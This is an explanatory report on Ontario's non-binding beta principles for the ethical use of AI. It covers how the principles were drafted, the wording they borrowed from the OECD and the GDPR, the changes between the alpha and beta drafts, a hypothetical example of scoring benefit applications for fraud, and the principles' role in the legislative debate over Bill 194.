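# Ontario's Beta Principles for the Ethical Use of AI and Data-Enhanced Technologies

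## Who wrote the principles and which texts they drew on

The beta principles are six short statements about how the Government of Ontario, Canada's most populous province, should use artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies. Their headings are "transparent and explainable", "good and fair", "safe", "accountable and responsible", "human centric", and "sensible and appropriate". The Law Commission of Ontario, an independent law reform agency, lists them in its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), which comments on a bill about cyber security and AI. The government offered the principles as non-binding guidance. A binding directive with six principles of its own replaced them on 1 December 2024, and the beta text's old web address now opens the Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, a page about the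 directive.

The Beta Principles use "data-enhanced technologies" to mean AI, machine learning (software that works out its rules from data) and automated decision systems, which make or help make decisions about people and organisations. The earlier alpha draft used the term "data-driven".

### The Ontario Digital Service

The principles came from the Ontario Digital Service, a central unit the province launched in 2017 to redesign public services and help ministries with digital projects. Its predecessor, a Digital Government Office, was set up in the 2016 budget, according to IT World Canada's *Ontario hires new Chief Digital Officer*. Hillary Hartley became Chief Digital Officer on 18 April 2017 under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 641/2017* (2017). Hartley came from 18F, a digital agency of the US federal government, and held the rank of deputy minister, the highest for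 an official in a ministry.

The unit behind the beta principles moved repeatedly within the government. *Making Digital Happen*, a report on the province's digital governance, records that Premier Doug Ford dropped the post of digital minister on taking office and moved the Chief Digital Officer to the Ministry of Government and Consumer Services. By 2021, the service was part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, as FWD50's *Hillary Hartley* (2021) shows. In *Ontario government disbands remnants of Ontario Digital Service*, Reevely (2024) described a division two management levels lower than the original, inside the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery, and reported on March 2024 memos that split up what was left. Less than three months later, the Law Commission quoted the beta principles to the government.

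Rank mattered because the unit had to persuade the rest of the government. Hartley wrote in the Government of Ontario's *Digital Action Plan 2018* that a central team could not deliver the change alone and that it would take all of the province's 60,000 or more public servants. Ryan Androsoff, a co-founder of the federal government's digital service, thought the job was unfinished when the Ontario unit closed. Androsoff told Hirdaramani, in *Canada’s digital government journey at a crossroads*, that there was wide consensus that the unit's culture had not taken hold across government.

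The government published the principles without naming who wrote them. The alpha, the Government of Ontario's *Principles for Ethical Use*, asked readers to send comments to Dalia Hashim, a policy adviser to Hartley. *It takes a village to foster responsible AI in government*, by Hau, Bihari and Hashim, describes how a few public servants met at a Toronto café, opened a shared Slack workspace and grew from five members to more than fifty within weeks. Several came from open data work, where publishing is the default. They shared case studies, including some in which a team had considered AI and decided against it, and according to the paper, this material shaped their approach to ethical use. They also invited comments from outsiders through GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code.

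### From alpha to beta

In software, an alpha is an early, rough version that developers show people to learn what is wrong with it, and a beta is a fuller version, open to the public while work on it continues. Digital government teams use the same labels for online services. Ontario's team used them for a policy text, which let the government publish a position on ethics without treating it as final. Both versions invited readers to try them, but the beta was more timid. The alpha encouraged readers to adopt "as much of the principles as possible", while the beta asked organisations to consider "to what degree" they could adopt them.

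The alpha version dates from 2020, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government’s Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021); the month is uncertain. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Accountable AI* (2022) lists a workshop that the Ontario Digital Service held with the Commission in November and December 2020. The province released its Digital and Data Strategy on 30 April 2021. McIntyre's *Ontario unveils digital and data strategy after two years of consultations* (2021) reported that the province planned to launch "beta" guidelines for AI that spring and summer.

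That timetable seems to have slipped. Ontario belongs to the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose members publish reform commitments and report on them. *Guide implementation of Ontario’s Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, the province's plan starting in September 2021, which the partnership hosts, describes the principles as "currently unreleased in Beta". Its first milestone is to put the beta on GitHub between September 2021 and October 2022. By 11 June 2024, the Law Commission could cite the beta from the government's website. The beta therefore appeared between the plan and that citation, but its exact date is unknown.

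Meanwhile, the government had started a larger project, the Trustworthy AI Framework, a planned collection of AI policies, guidance and rules. The Ontario Digital Service consulted the public on it from 7 May to 4 June 2021, asking about three draft commitments rather than the six principles. *Government data*, the Government of Ontario's web page indexing the province's data policies, lists the consultation and the "AI guidelines" separately, so officials were treating them as distinct pieces of work.

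The privacy commissioner recorded the three commitments as they first stood:

- **No AI in secret.** People would know when, why and how the government uses algorithms, and what their rights are if harm occurs.
- **AI use Ontarians can trust.** Rules and tools would match the risk of each use.
- **AI that serves all Ontarians.** People would benefit economically and socially from AI that respects individual rights and reflects the province's communities.

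The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) summarises the replies. People worried about their privacy. They wanted to know when software was making decisions about them, to contest the result and to get a human review on request. Survey respondents ranked rights against biased decisions, such as a right to contest and a right to opt out, highest among the possible actions under the first commitment. The summary does not give the number of respondents, so the rankings show an order of preference among people who chose to reply but little about Ontarians at large.

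The Ontario Human Rights Commission asked the province to enact the framework in legislation and regulations, according to Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*. ONN, a network speaking for the province's 58,000 nonprofits, made the same request in its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), with decisions on social assistance and organ waiting lists in mind. The privacy commissioner made the more basic request that the province define AI and state which institutions the framework covers.

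Officials promised actions under each commitment for fall 2021. No single launch date for the framework is known, and there may not be one, since the government still described the framework as under development when it included the beta principles. On that earlier version of its framework page, the Government of Ontario had turned the three commitments into "strategic priorities". The third, AI that serves everyone, no longer mentioned economic benefit and instead guaranteed processes for challenging decisions, which respondents had asked for most insistently.

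### What the drafters said they had read

In the alpha, the drafters reported "extensive jurisdictional scans" of ethical principles around the world, naming the United States, the European Union and "major research consortiums". In the introduction to the beta, they added New Zealand at the head of the list and replaced the consortiums with "major research organizations", giving the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as the one example. That label is odd because the OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, including Canada, and its AI principles are a political agreement. According to an OECD flyer (2019), member countries adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, and they were the first AI principles that governments had signed up to.

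Coming last in the beta's list, and missing from the alpha's, the OECD looks like a minor influence. The wording of the alpha tells otherwise. The OECD issued its principles in two forms that matter here: the formal Recommendation, and the flyer, which boils each principle down to a sentence. Ontario's drafters used both. (The OECD revised the Recommendation in 2024, so the 2019 wording is the one to compare.)

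| Subject | OECD wording in 2019 | What Ontario's drafters did with it in the alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Flyer: disclosure so that people "understand AI-based outcomes and can challenge them" | Changed "should" to "must"; named automated decisions and machine learning as well as AI; added that people can "discuss" and "improve" outcomes |
| Rule of law, in design | Flyer: design that "respects the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity" | Kept the sentence almost whole; cut its example, human intervention |
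| Rule of law, in conduct | Recommendation: "AI actors" should respect a list of values running from freedom to labour rights | Kept the list and its order; put "Designers, policy makers and developers" in place of "AI actors" |
| Human control | Recommendation: "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination" | Moved it from fairness to safety; added a complete halt of the system |
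| Safety | Flyer: systems must function "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles" | Changed only the subject of the sentence |
| Accountability | Flyer: those "developing, deploying or operating AI systems" answer for their proper functioning | Added one word, "ongoing" |

Ontario's safety principle matches the OECD's for 22 consecutive words, which rules out coincidence. A slip in the accountability principle also suggests copying. The OECD's version holds organisations accountable for systems "in line with the above principles". Accountability is the last of the OECD's five principles, so "above" covers the other four. Ontario put accountability fourth out of six but kept the phrase, so, read literally, its version held nobody accountable for the last two principles, "human centric" and "sensible and appropriate".

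None of this was improper, since the drafters wrote that their approach "references and harmonizes with known standards" and the OECD hopes that governments will build on its texts. But the flyer they chose omitted two instructions that followed the sentence on safety in the OECD's full Recommendation. The first was to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an outcome and respond to inquiries. The second was to apply systematic risk management at each phase of a system's life. Ontario's alpha principles called for monitoring and for planning against failures, but not for traceability. Traceability was probably the more useful of the two instructions for a public body that may have to justify a decision years afterwards.

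### A phrase from European data protection law

One sentence under transparency comes from a different source, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where software has made decisions about individuals, the alpha calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved" to be available, along with the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing "for the data subject". "Data subject" is the European term for the person described by personal data, and it appears nowhere else in the alpha. All of this wording appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks to see what the organisation holds.

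European lawyers disagreed about what the formula requires. Some scholars held that it gives people only a limited right to information about how a system works. Moerel and Storm, in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argued that people also have a right to an explanation of the particular decision. They conceded that this right appears explicitly only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding. Their case rested on Article 22(3), which requires organisations to offer at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. They argued that the words "at least" leave room for an explanation too.

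Under the narrow reading, a lender might send every applicant a letter saying that it takes income into account. Under the wide reading, the lender would tell an applicant refused a loan on an income of €50,000 that €60,000 would have been enough, an example that Moerel and Storm use.

Ontario's drafters used the European wording in the alpha but omitted Article 22, which provides the best argument for the wide reading. The European duty applies chiefly to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, while the alpha sets no such threshold of seriousness. The beta drops the European wording. The passage that the Law Commission quoted calls for a "meaningful explanation" that covers what the decision was and how it was made, which is much closer to what Moerel and Storm wanted.

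### The federal principles

In the alpha, the drafters also wrote that Ontario's principles complement the federal ones "by addressing a gap concerning specificity". This claim is hard to test fairly, because the Government of Canada's *Guiding principles for the use of AI in government* (2024) dates from some four years after the alpha, so the drafters cannot have been referring to it. The claim does not hold up well against that later list, whose twelve points include publishing source code, training data and independent audits, setting up controlled test environments, training civil servants, and choosing zero-emissions systems where appropriate. The alpha has nothing so concrete on any of these. Its drafters even described their definitions of "good" and "fair" as "intentionally vague", so that designers would think about everyone a system might affect.

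Ontario's principles were more exact than the federal ones in places. The drafters wanted someone to identify, before deployment, the person, group or organisation that would answer for a system, and they wanted a way to shut the system down. But the detailed federal rules were in the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, not in the federal principles. Most federal departments had to comply with the directive, and the Law Commission of Ontario's *Regulating AI* (2021) recommended it as a starting point for the provinces. Ontario had no equivalent. In the beta, the drafters still described their principles as a complement to the federal ones, but dropped the remark about specificity.

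### Headings without a counterpart, and text written for everyone

Four of Ontario's six headings correspond fairly closely to OECD principles, but "human centric" is a doubtful match. The OECD's principle on "human-centred values and fairness" concerns rights and democratic values, which Ontario put under "good and fair". Ontario's drafters meant something closer to product design: keep the human user as the main consideration, look at direct and indirect effects on that user, and keep a person involved in running the system. Digital service teams think this way about websites and forms, so the heading may come as much from the unit's own habits as from any foreign text. The closest published match is "human agency and oversight", the first of seven requirements in the ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI.

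"Sensible and appropriate" has no clear match, and the drafters seem to have coined the heading themselves. It covers the circumstances of particular sectors, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, environmental and social side effects, and advice from experts in technology and ethics. Parts of this resemble the OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth and well-being, and the European group's sixth requirement, on society and the environment. The European group also gave privacy its own requirement, whereas the alpha includes it as one item in a list of values.

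The OECD wrote for "AI actors", meaning every organisation or individual with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, from technology companies to hospitals. Reusing its text had advantages for Ontario. Canada had already agreed to it, and suppliers that sell in several countries would meet familiar terms in the province, which is what the drafters meant by creating "clarity rather than barriers for innovation". Borrowing from the flyer also made the accountability principle firmer, because the flyer leaves out the full Recommendation's qualifications about each actor's role, the context and the state of the art.

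A text addressed to both governments and companies cannot include anything specific to government. When an Ontario ministry makes a decision that affects someone's rights or interests, it owes that person a fair procedure. The Law Commission's 2024 submission lists the elements: notice of the case to meet, a chance to take part, a decision-maker with an open mind, and reasons. A software company owes its customers no such procedure. The OECD's wording is also weaker than Ontario's legal position. AI actors "should respect" human rights and the rule of law, whereas an Ontario ministry must already by law comply with the Charter and the province's Human Rights Code, regardless of its ethical principles.

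In its one attempt to fit the OECD's sentence on values to its own staff, Ontario narrowed it to "designers, policy makers and developers." This wording leaves out the procurement officer who buys a system and the caseworker who acts on its score, both of whom the OECD's broader term could include. The alpha version mentions people who deploy or operate a system only under accountability.

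## What the six principles ask for

In the alpha version, the Government of Ontario followed each principle with a passage on why it matters. The government posted a summary of reviewers' comments on GitHub with most names removed. The summary does not show how many people made each objection, so some objections may come from a single reviewer.

The wording of the beta shows how the drafters responded to the comments. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Bill 194* (2024) quotes five sentences from the beta, all in the first two principles. Christiaen (2022), in *No Longer Can Be Ignored*, summarised all six principles for business readers on 28 January 2022 and wrote that the government had released them earlier that month. The summary is short, so it may omit points from the alpha that were still in the beta.

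### Terms the alpha left undefined

One reviewer pointed out that the alpha version neither spelled out nor defined the initials AI and ML. The reviewer thought an automated decision would be harder to define, and asked whether computing a risk score for a person counts as one. Officials would need the answer to know whether the principles applied to their system. Another comment noted that some software only flags or sorts information for a human who then decides.

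The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had the same difficulty with the Trustworthy AI Framework in 2021. The commissioner saw no clear line between AI and the statistical analysis that governments have long done. Software that checks a benefit application against fixed criteria would probably count as an algorithm but not as AI. The commissioner also cited the federal definition of automated decision-making, which includes technology that "assists" human judgement as well as technology that replaces it.

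The beta's new term, "data-enhanced", did not settle what counts as AI. Neither the sentences the Law Commission quotes nor Christiaen's summary defines AI. But the drafters addressed the risk-score question by rewriting the rule on explanations.

### Transparent and explainable

The alpha version contains two duties under this heading. The first is public disclosure, adapted from the OECD. The drafters reasoned that people cannot hold the government to account for algorithms they have never heard of, and they were especially concerned about historically disadvantaged groups. They wanted explanations in plain language, for the public as well as for technical readers. A separate alpha document, the Transparency Guidelines, covered this in more detail, and the Law Commission asked in a memo why the government kept two overlapping documents separate.

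The second duty concerns individual decisions. One reviewer found the sentence too long and proposed a replacement, which the drafters seem to have worked from.

| | Alpha | Reviewer's rewrite | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | Software has made an "individualized and automated" decision | Automation has made a decision | Automation has made a decision or assisted with one |
| **Whom the decision is about** | "Humans" | A human | Left open |
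| **What should be available** | Information about "the logic involved" | A meaningful explanation of how the decision was made | A meaningful explanation of what the decision was and how it was made |
| **Consequences** | Significance and "envisaged consequences" for the "data subject" | "Envisaged consequences" | "The consequences" |
| **Who judges whether it is meaningful** | Not stated | Not stated | "The person requesting it" |

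The words "or assist with" are the most important change in the beta. They extend the duty to the many government systems that produce a score or recommendation for an official, who then makes the decision. The reviewer's rewrite doesn't include these words, but they fit the comments about risk scores and sorting tools and resemble the federal definition.

The beta does not specify whom the decision must be about. This also addressed a reviewer's warning that "about humans" might exclude companies. Under the beta, a small firm that loses a grant application can ask for an explanation, just as a person can.

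The last row is a smaller gain than it looks. The applicant, and not just a data scientist, must now be able to follow the explanation. But "the person requesting it" suggests that people have to ask for one, and someone who does not know that software was involved has little reason to ask. The duty of public disclosure was meant to address this. The phrase "meaningful explanation" outlasted the rest of the beta, and the Government of Ontario used it again in the 2024 Directive.

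### Good and fair

Under the second principle, designers should build systems that respect the rule of law, human rights and a list of values. The drafters argued that algorithms change over their lifetime, so a system has to be fair at the outset, in the data it uses and for as long as it runs. They left "good" and "fair" vague on purpose, which made some reviewers unsure how designers would apply the principle. One asked how developers were supposed to build apps that reflect diversity and social justice. Another doubted that designers would know how to respect "internationally recognized labor rights".

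The beta's shorter list keeps dignity, autonomy, privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, equality and fairness, but drops freedom, diversity, social justice and labour rights. The sentence before the list now adds "civil liberties" to human rights, and that term probably covers much of what "freedom" did.

Most of the remaining values are easier to work with. Privacy and non-discrimination are backed by statutes and case law, so a designer can take questions about them to a ministry lawyer, who would struggle to give a legal test for social justice. The reviewers had asked the government for examples, not deletions. They suggested testing the data for quality and bias, testing decisions for unintended outcomes, and carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured questionnaire about a system's risks. None of these appears in the passage that the Law Commission quotes.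 The deletions also removed labour rights, which would have mattered to public servants whose work a system allocates or monitors.

Another reviewer objected that the alpha treated legal obligations as values. Ontario law protects privacy and human rights, and the reviewer wanted the text to put compliance first and extra safeguards second. The drafters did not make this change. In the beta, they wrote that technologies "should" respect human rights and democratic values, giving both the same force in the same sentence.

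The Beta Principles include one useful change that nobody requested in the published comments. They cover how technologies are "designed and operated", so they include caseworkers, whom the alpha version's wording left out, although the beta wording no longer names anyone.

### Safe

The alpha's safety rule covers robustness and security, continual risk assessment, and safeguards that designers settle before launch, including a way to halt the system completely. The drafters justified the rule on different grounds, warning that automated decisions can amplify "undesirable patterns" in the data and that people must be able to correct a system whose decisions are "no longer agreeable".

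A reviewer noticed that this returned to the subject of "good and fair". Another could not tell what danger the drafters had in mind or why anyone would need to stop a system, and proposed separate definitions. A robust system would be free of errors and cope with varied inputs, a secure one would resist attack and tampering, and a safe one would not endanger anyone's body or health. On that view, the principle matters most for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical devices. A reviewer also found "no longer agreeable" a weak description of unfair decisions.

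In Christiaen's paraphrase of the beta, safeguards should ensure that technologies "operate as intended" throughout their life cycle. Taken on its own, that phrase reduces safety to reliability. This is one idea instead of two, but a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still treat people badly. The reviewer's narrower definition would not have helped much either, since few decisions about benefits or licences threaten anyone physically. The alpha's version was muddled, but it required a way to stop a system because its decisions were bad, even if it was running perfectly.

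### Accountable and responsible

The alpha version makes organisations and individuals accountable for their AI systems. It calls for periodic audits or peer reviews to catch biases that have emerged, and for a process of redress. It also calls for a person, group or organisation to be identified before deployment, so that anyone seeking redress knows where to go.

Reviewers thought it mattered a great deal whether a person or an organisation was responsible. One wrote that if an organisation is responsible, each member may assume the job belongs to someone else, and wanted a named individual, such as the head of a department. In Christiaen's summary of the beta, the responsible party is still the organisation that deploys the system. This has some merit, since officials change jobs and a ministry has the budget to fix problems. But a ministry can be accountable in general while nobody in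 it has the task of checking the software. The same was possible under the alpha, whose responsible party could be a "person, group of people or organization".

The same reviewer noticed that the phrase "above principles" left no one accountable for the last two principles, and suggested "other principles" instead. Christiaen's paraphrase uses "the other principles", so the drafters probably accepted the correction.

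They did less about audits. A reviewer complained that "periodically" was too vague and asked how often. Christiaen uses "regularly", which is no more exact.

The alpha was also unclear about redress. It describes redress as a way "to better understand how a given decision was made", and a reviewer asked whether people could also challenge the decision. An applicant who learns why they were turned down but can do nothing about it has not received redress in the ordinary sense. The Government of Ontario did promise processes for challenging decisions, as part of its wider framework, on the web page that introduced the beta.

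### Human centric

Besides putting "human users" first, the alpha version asked developers to build systems that reflect the factors a human decision-maker would consider, and to be ready to remove an algorithm entirely. The concern was that a government seeking efficiency might harm people.

A reviewer asked whether "the user" is the official who works with the system, the person whose data it processes, or someone typing questions into a chatbot. The reviewer allowed that the drafters may have meant all three, but these users' interests differ. A caseworker may want software that clears files quickly, while an applicant may prefer a slower system that makes fewer mistakes.

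Another comment cited the AI principles of Digital Nations, a group of governments that cooperate on digital services. Those principles start from a clear user need and a public benefit, which the government should document and publish. The drafters apparently adopted only part of this. Christiaen quotes the beta as calling for design "with a clearly articulated public benefit" and adds that it encourages human-centred design.

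A public benefit is easier to identify than "the user", and having to state one might stop a ministry from buying software simply because it is new. Replacing the user with a public benefit also changes whose interests come first. A system that saved the province money by making life harder for applicants would have failed the alpha's test, at least if applicants counted as users, but under the beta the savings could be the public benefit.

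### Sensible and appropriate

The sixth principle covers considerations that did not fit under the other five, from the needs of particular sectors to environmental side effects. The drafters explained that the first five principles are only a starting point because systems differ so much.

The Beta Principles also say that technologies should "align" with the "Canadian Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms", which gets the Charter's name wrong, and with "Federal and Provincial AI Ethical Use", which seems to be missing its last word. A reviewer replied that government systems have to comply with the Charter, not just align with it. The distinction matters because a designer who reads "align" may weigh Charter rights against cost and convenience, and no ethical guideline can permit a ministry to do that.

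A reviewer also could not tell whether the passage on side effects meant the energy that an AI system consumes or the use of AI in environmental decisions such as development permits. Either way, the reviewer found it too vague to serve the same purpose as the federal impact assessment, which requires officials to answer set questions about possible harm.

According to Christiaen's summary of the beta, people should consider the sector where the technology will operate under the sixth principle. Christiaen found the six principles broad and thought they gave businesses little practical guidance, though the government had admitted that they needed more work.

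### A hypothetical case: scoring benefit applications for fraud

Suppose an Ontario ministry buys software that gives every application for income support a fraud score from 0 to 100. Applications that score above 70 go to an official, who reads the file and decides. The official refuses an application that scored 82.

Under the beta, the applicant can ask what the decision was, how the ministry reached it and what follows from it, because the software assisted the human who made it. The answer should make sense to the applicant. Under the alpha, the ministry could have argued that it owed no explanation about the software because a human made the decision. The beta applies whether the software uses machine learning or a checklist of twenty fixed rules, since "automation" covers both.

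How much the ministry has to reveal is less clear. It might mention the score but withhold the factors behind it so that fraudsters cannot learn to avoid them. It might not know the factors itself, because suppliers sometimes withhold details of their models as intellectual property, as the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario warned. An honest applicant whose payment arrives a month late, after a review that found nothing, may never learn that a score was used and so may not know to ask about it.

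Fairness raises the question of how much error is acceptable. Suppose software screens 10,000 applicants for fraud in a year, and 100 of them are committing it. The software flags 80 of those 100, along with 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, which is 495 people. Of the 575 people flagged, 86% have done nothing wrong. The principles provide no way to decide whether that is acceptable.

The software may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. The Law Commission of Ontario notes that fraud data can result from biased practices, and that software may misread a disability as a sign of fraud. If the software wrongly flagged 4% of honest applicants without disabilities and 8% of honest applicants with disabilities, the words "non-discrimination" and "equality" would give the ministry good reason to investigate, but they don't specify how to measure the gap or how large a gap is too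 large.

The software might well pass as safe under Christiaen's wording, because it could produce those 495 false alarms while operating exactly as intended. The alpha requires a way to switch the software off but does not specify who has the authority to do so. A caseworker who notices a run of bad flags might have to persuade a manager, who might have to persuade the deputy minister, while applications keep coming in.

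The ministry is accountable for all this even though a supplier wrote the software, and the official cannot simply blame the score. Regular audits should eventually reveal the pattern, but "regular" could mean every year or every five years, and 495 honest people will already have gone through a fraud review by the end of the first year.

The ministry can easily name a public benefit, since the province would lose less money to fraud. Considering the sector ought to make it more cautious, because people who apply for income support may not be able to pay the rent if a review delays their money. A reviewer of the alpha version had suggested also asking whether a system is necessary at all and whether it would unduly harm the client. Those questions would have required the ministry to check, before buying a system, whether its officials could catch as much fraud by reviewing a random sample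 of files.

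## What followed from the principles being guidance

The beta principles were non-binding guidance, so an Ontario official who ignored them broke no rule. Guidance is the weakest of the four main kinds of instrument through which the province can govern its own use of AI.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who has to follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A unit within a ministry | Nobody | The beta principles |
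| Directive | Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers | Ministries and the provincial agencies it covers | The 2024 Directive |
| Regulation | Cabinet or a minister, using powers that a statute grants | The bodies that the regulation names | Rules made under the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA) |
| Statute | The Legislative Assembly | Everyone it covers | EDSTA |

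Changing a statute takes a public debate, but cabinet can change a directive or a regulation without a vote in the legislature. The Ontario Digital Service could revise the beta principles even more easily.

The Government of Ontario invited readers to consider "to what degree" to adopt the principles, which left them free to adopt none. The page that introduced the principles did not require ministries to get approval before using a system or to report on it afterwards. No regulator enforced the principles, and they gave people no remedy. If the ministry in the fraud-scoring example had refused to explain its decision, the applicant could have quoted the beta principles in a letter of complaint, but a court would have had little to enforce because adopting them was optional.

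### The law that applied anyway

The applicant would still have had rights under the Charter, the Human Rights Code and administrative law, and privacy law would have limited what the ministry could do with the applicant's personal information. If the software had mistaken signs of a disability for fraud, the applicant could have claimed discrimination under the Code, and the duty of fairness could have required the ministry to give reasons.

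These laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, and only if the person affected finds out. Susie Lindsay, counsel at the Law Commission, made much the same point to a committee of the legislature on 15 November 2024 (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). Lindsay added that governments in Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands had used AI systems that discriminated, even though those countries had human rights laws similar to Ontario's.

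Chris Glover, an opposition member, described the Australian case to the committee six days later (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). A welfare programme that began in 2015 compared people's tax records with the income they had reported. It wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people, and a judge in a class action later condemned it. Designers who followed the beta principles would consider such harms before launch, when the general law does least to prevent them. The principles' value therefore depended on how many officials chose to follow them.

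### The case for starting with guidance

The government wanted to give organisations clarity without hindering innovation. It said it was in the "early stages of bringing these principles to life" and asked for feedback, so it expected to learn from early users. It also addressed the principles to any organisation that wanted to adopt them. A hospital, a city or a software company could use the beta as a model, whereas a cabinet directive would have applied only to ministries and provincial agencies.

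The Beta Principles left key terms undefined, which was another practical reason to issue them as guidance. Officials can work with that in a guideline, but a ministry facing a binding rule needs to know whether it covers a spreadsheet that ranks applications. Guidance was also quicker to issue, and the beta came out almost three years before the 2024 Directive took effect.

The government offered an email address for feedback but did not require anyone to report what happened when they tried the principles, which weakens the argument about learning. Enthusiasts were the most likely to respond, and a ministry that had never opened the document had no reason to write.

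### The Law Commission's objection

The Law Commission of Ontario argued against relying on guidance in June 2021, about seven months before the beta appeared. In *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), it praised the province for moving step by step and consulting the public. But it considered ethical guidelines insufficient because they are not specific enough and rely on voluntary compliance. It accepted that they could supplement legal duties but not replace them.

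The commission wanted the rules set in a statute, so that any later change would face public review. It also asked for a mandatory public register of AI systems and for published impact assessments. Until the rules were in place, it wanted the province not to buy or use high-risk systems, which included those for fraud detection and decisions about benefits.

In 2024 the Law Commission of Ontario applied the same reasoning to impact assessments, arguing that public bodies were unlikely to use voluntary ones consistently. The gaps are likely to be worse than random ones, because the teams that skip an optional questionnaire will probably be the careless ones.

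### What the federal government did instead

The federal government had already taken a middle course between guidance and a statute with its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, a committee of federal ministers. A department planning an automated system first answers about 60 questions on the project, its likely impact and the planned safeguards. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, which determine how much peer review, notice and explanation it needs. The department must then publish the assessment.

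At every level, departments must announce in plain language on their websites that they use automation in a decision, and give the people affected a meaningful explanation. At the two highest levels, they must also describe how the system works, what training data it uses and what any audits found. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

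Ontario's beta principles shared several of these aims, especially the meaningful explanation, but had no procedure that forced someone to consider them before launch. The federal directive is also evidence that binding rules, like guidance, can change with experience. The Treasury Board had reviewed it three times by 2022, and after the third review extended it to internal government services and required departments to release assessments before a system goes into production.

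It does not cover criminal justice. Departments also assess their own systems, so they may understate the risks, which is partly why the commission wanted assessments published.

### Eight tools in 2021 and the same eight in 2024

A public catalogue of the algorithms and data-driven tools that the Ontario Public Service uses is the best available test of voluntary disclosure in Ontario. Ministries could list their tools but did not have to. In March 2021 the catalogue had eight tools, including a COVID-19 self-assessment, a screening tool for courthouses and several tools from the agriculture ministry. The Law Commission called it a good start that year and advised the province to make listing compulsory.

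The Law Commission of Ontario checked again on 10 June 2024 and found the same eight. It could no longer find a passage where the government had explained why public notice of AI mattered.

More than three years without a new entry is strong evidence that voluntary listing had stalled. It seems unlikely that no ministry adopted a new algorithmic tool in that time, and the COVID-19 entries still listed suggest that nobody was maintaining the list. But the catalogue doesn't show how much was missing, because the total number of systems is unknown. Its eight entries would cover 80% of the systems if ministries were running ten, but only 4% if they were running 200.

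The catalogue is much weaker evidence about the beta principles. It was a separate project that began before the beta came out, and it bears on only one of the principles' aims, public disclosure. Whether a ministry listed a tool there does not show whether it tested the tool for bias or explained its decisions to applicants.

### The principles as a yardstick for Bill 194

The government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. One part of it, EDSTA, would let the province regulate AI across the public sector. In its submission the following month, the Law Commission of Ontario compared the bill with what the government had already published. It quoted the beta principles on explanations and rights, then looked for matching provisions in the bill.

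The commission found no provisions in the bill on human rights, civil liberties, non-discrimination, equality or fairness, and none requiring explanations. The bill also didn't guarantee a way to challenge decisions, which the government had promised in its Trustworthy AI Framework. The sections on AI filled about a page and a half and, as the commission read them, didn't cover police, courts or tribunals.

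The commission asked the government to write trustworthy AI principles into the bill and to add human rights and procedural fairness to its preamble. It also wanted people to have the right to know when a public body used AI in a decision about them and to contest the result.

The commission treated the beta principles as a firmer promise than they were, referring to the province's "earlier commitments" when the text said only what "should" happen. The comparison was still awkward for the government because critics could now quote its own official standard, even though no court would enforce it.

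### The government's reply

At a hearing on 14 November 2024, Glover asked Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for the bill, whether he would add a statement that public bodies must use AI in ways that are safe, transparent and "human rights-affirming", among other things (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). McCarthy replied that the bill already built on the Trustworthy AI Framework, and listed "no AI in secret", human judgement and risk assessment among its principles. When asked again about human rights, he said that "the bill speaks for itself".

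The reply was partly fair, because the bill had provisions on public information, human oversight and risk management. But each would apply only to the bodies and circumstances that later regulations specified, and none mentioned discrimination.

McCarthy mainly argued that AI and cyber attacks change quickly, and that cabinet can amend a regulation faster than the legislature can amend a statute. Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, accepted this for detailed standards but wanted the core principles in the statute, since hardly anyone disagreed with them. Kosseim's argument was stronger, because a duty to be fair does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes, and Ontario's own six headings had lasted since 2020. Regulations did not bring quick rules on AI either. Those that took effect on 1 July 2026 concern cyber security and children's data, according to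 the Government of Ontario's web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*.

The committee went through the bill clause by clause on 21 November. Government members defeated each of these opposition amendments by six votes to one, and Brian Riddell gave their reasons.

| Amendment | Riddell's reason for opposing it |
|---|---|
| A governance framework requiring respect for human rights and a risk assessment before use | It largely duplicated existing frameworks and reduced flexibility |
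| Publication of the results of compliance assessments | Attackers could use the information to find weaknesses |
| A process for complaints about AI systems | The power to make regulations already covered this |
| A ban on listed uses, including social scoring and automated decision-making | It was too restrictive, and "existing ethical guidelines" already addressed many of the concerns |

Riddell had a point about the ban, which would have outlawed every kind of automated decision, however harmless. But Riddell, a government member, also cited unnamed, voluntary ethical guidelines as a reason to leave limits out of the law. The known wording of the beta, the province's own ethical guidance on AI, prohibits no particular use, and the commission had warned in 2021 against using guidance as a substitute for legal limits.

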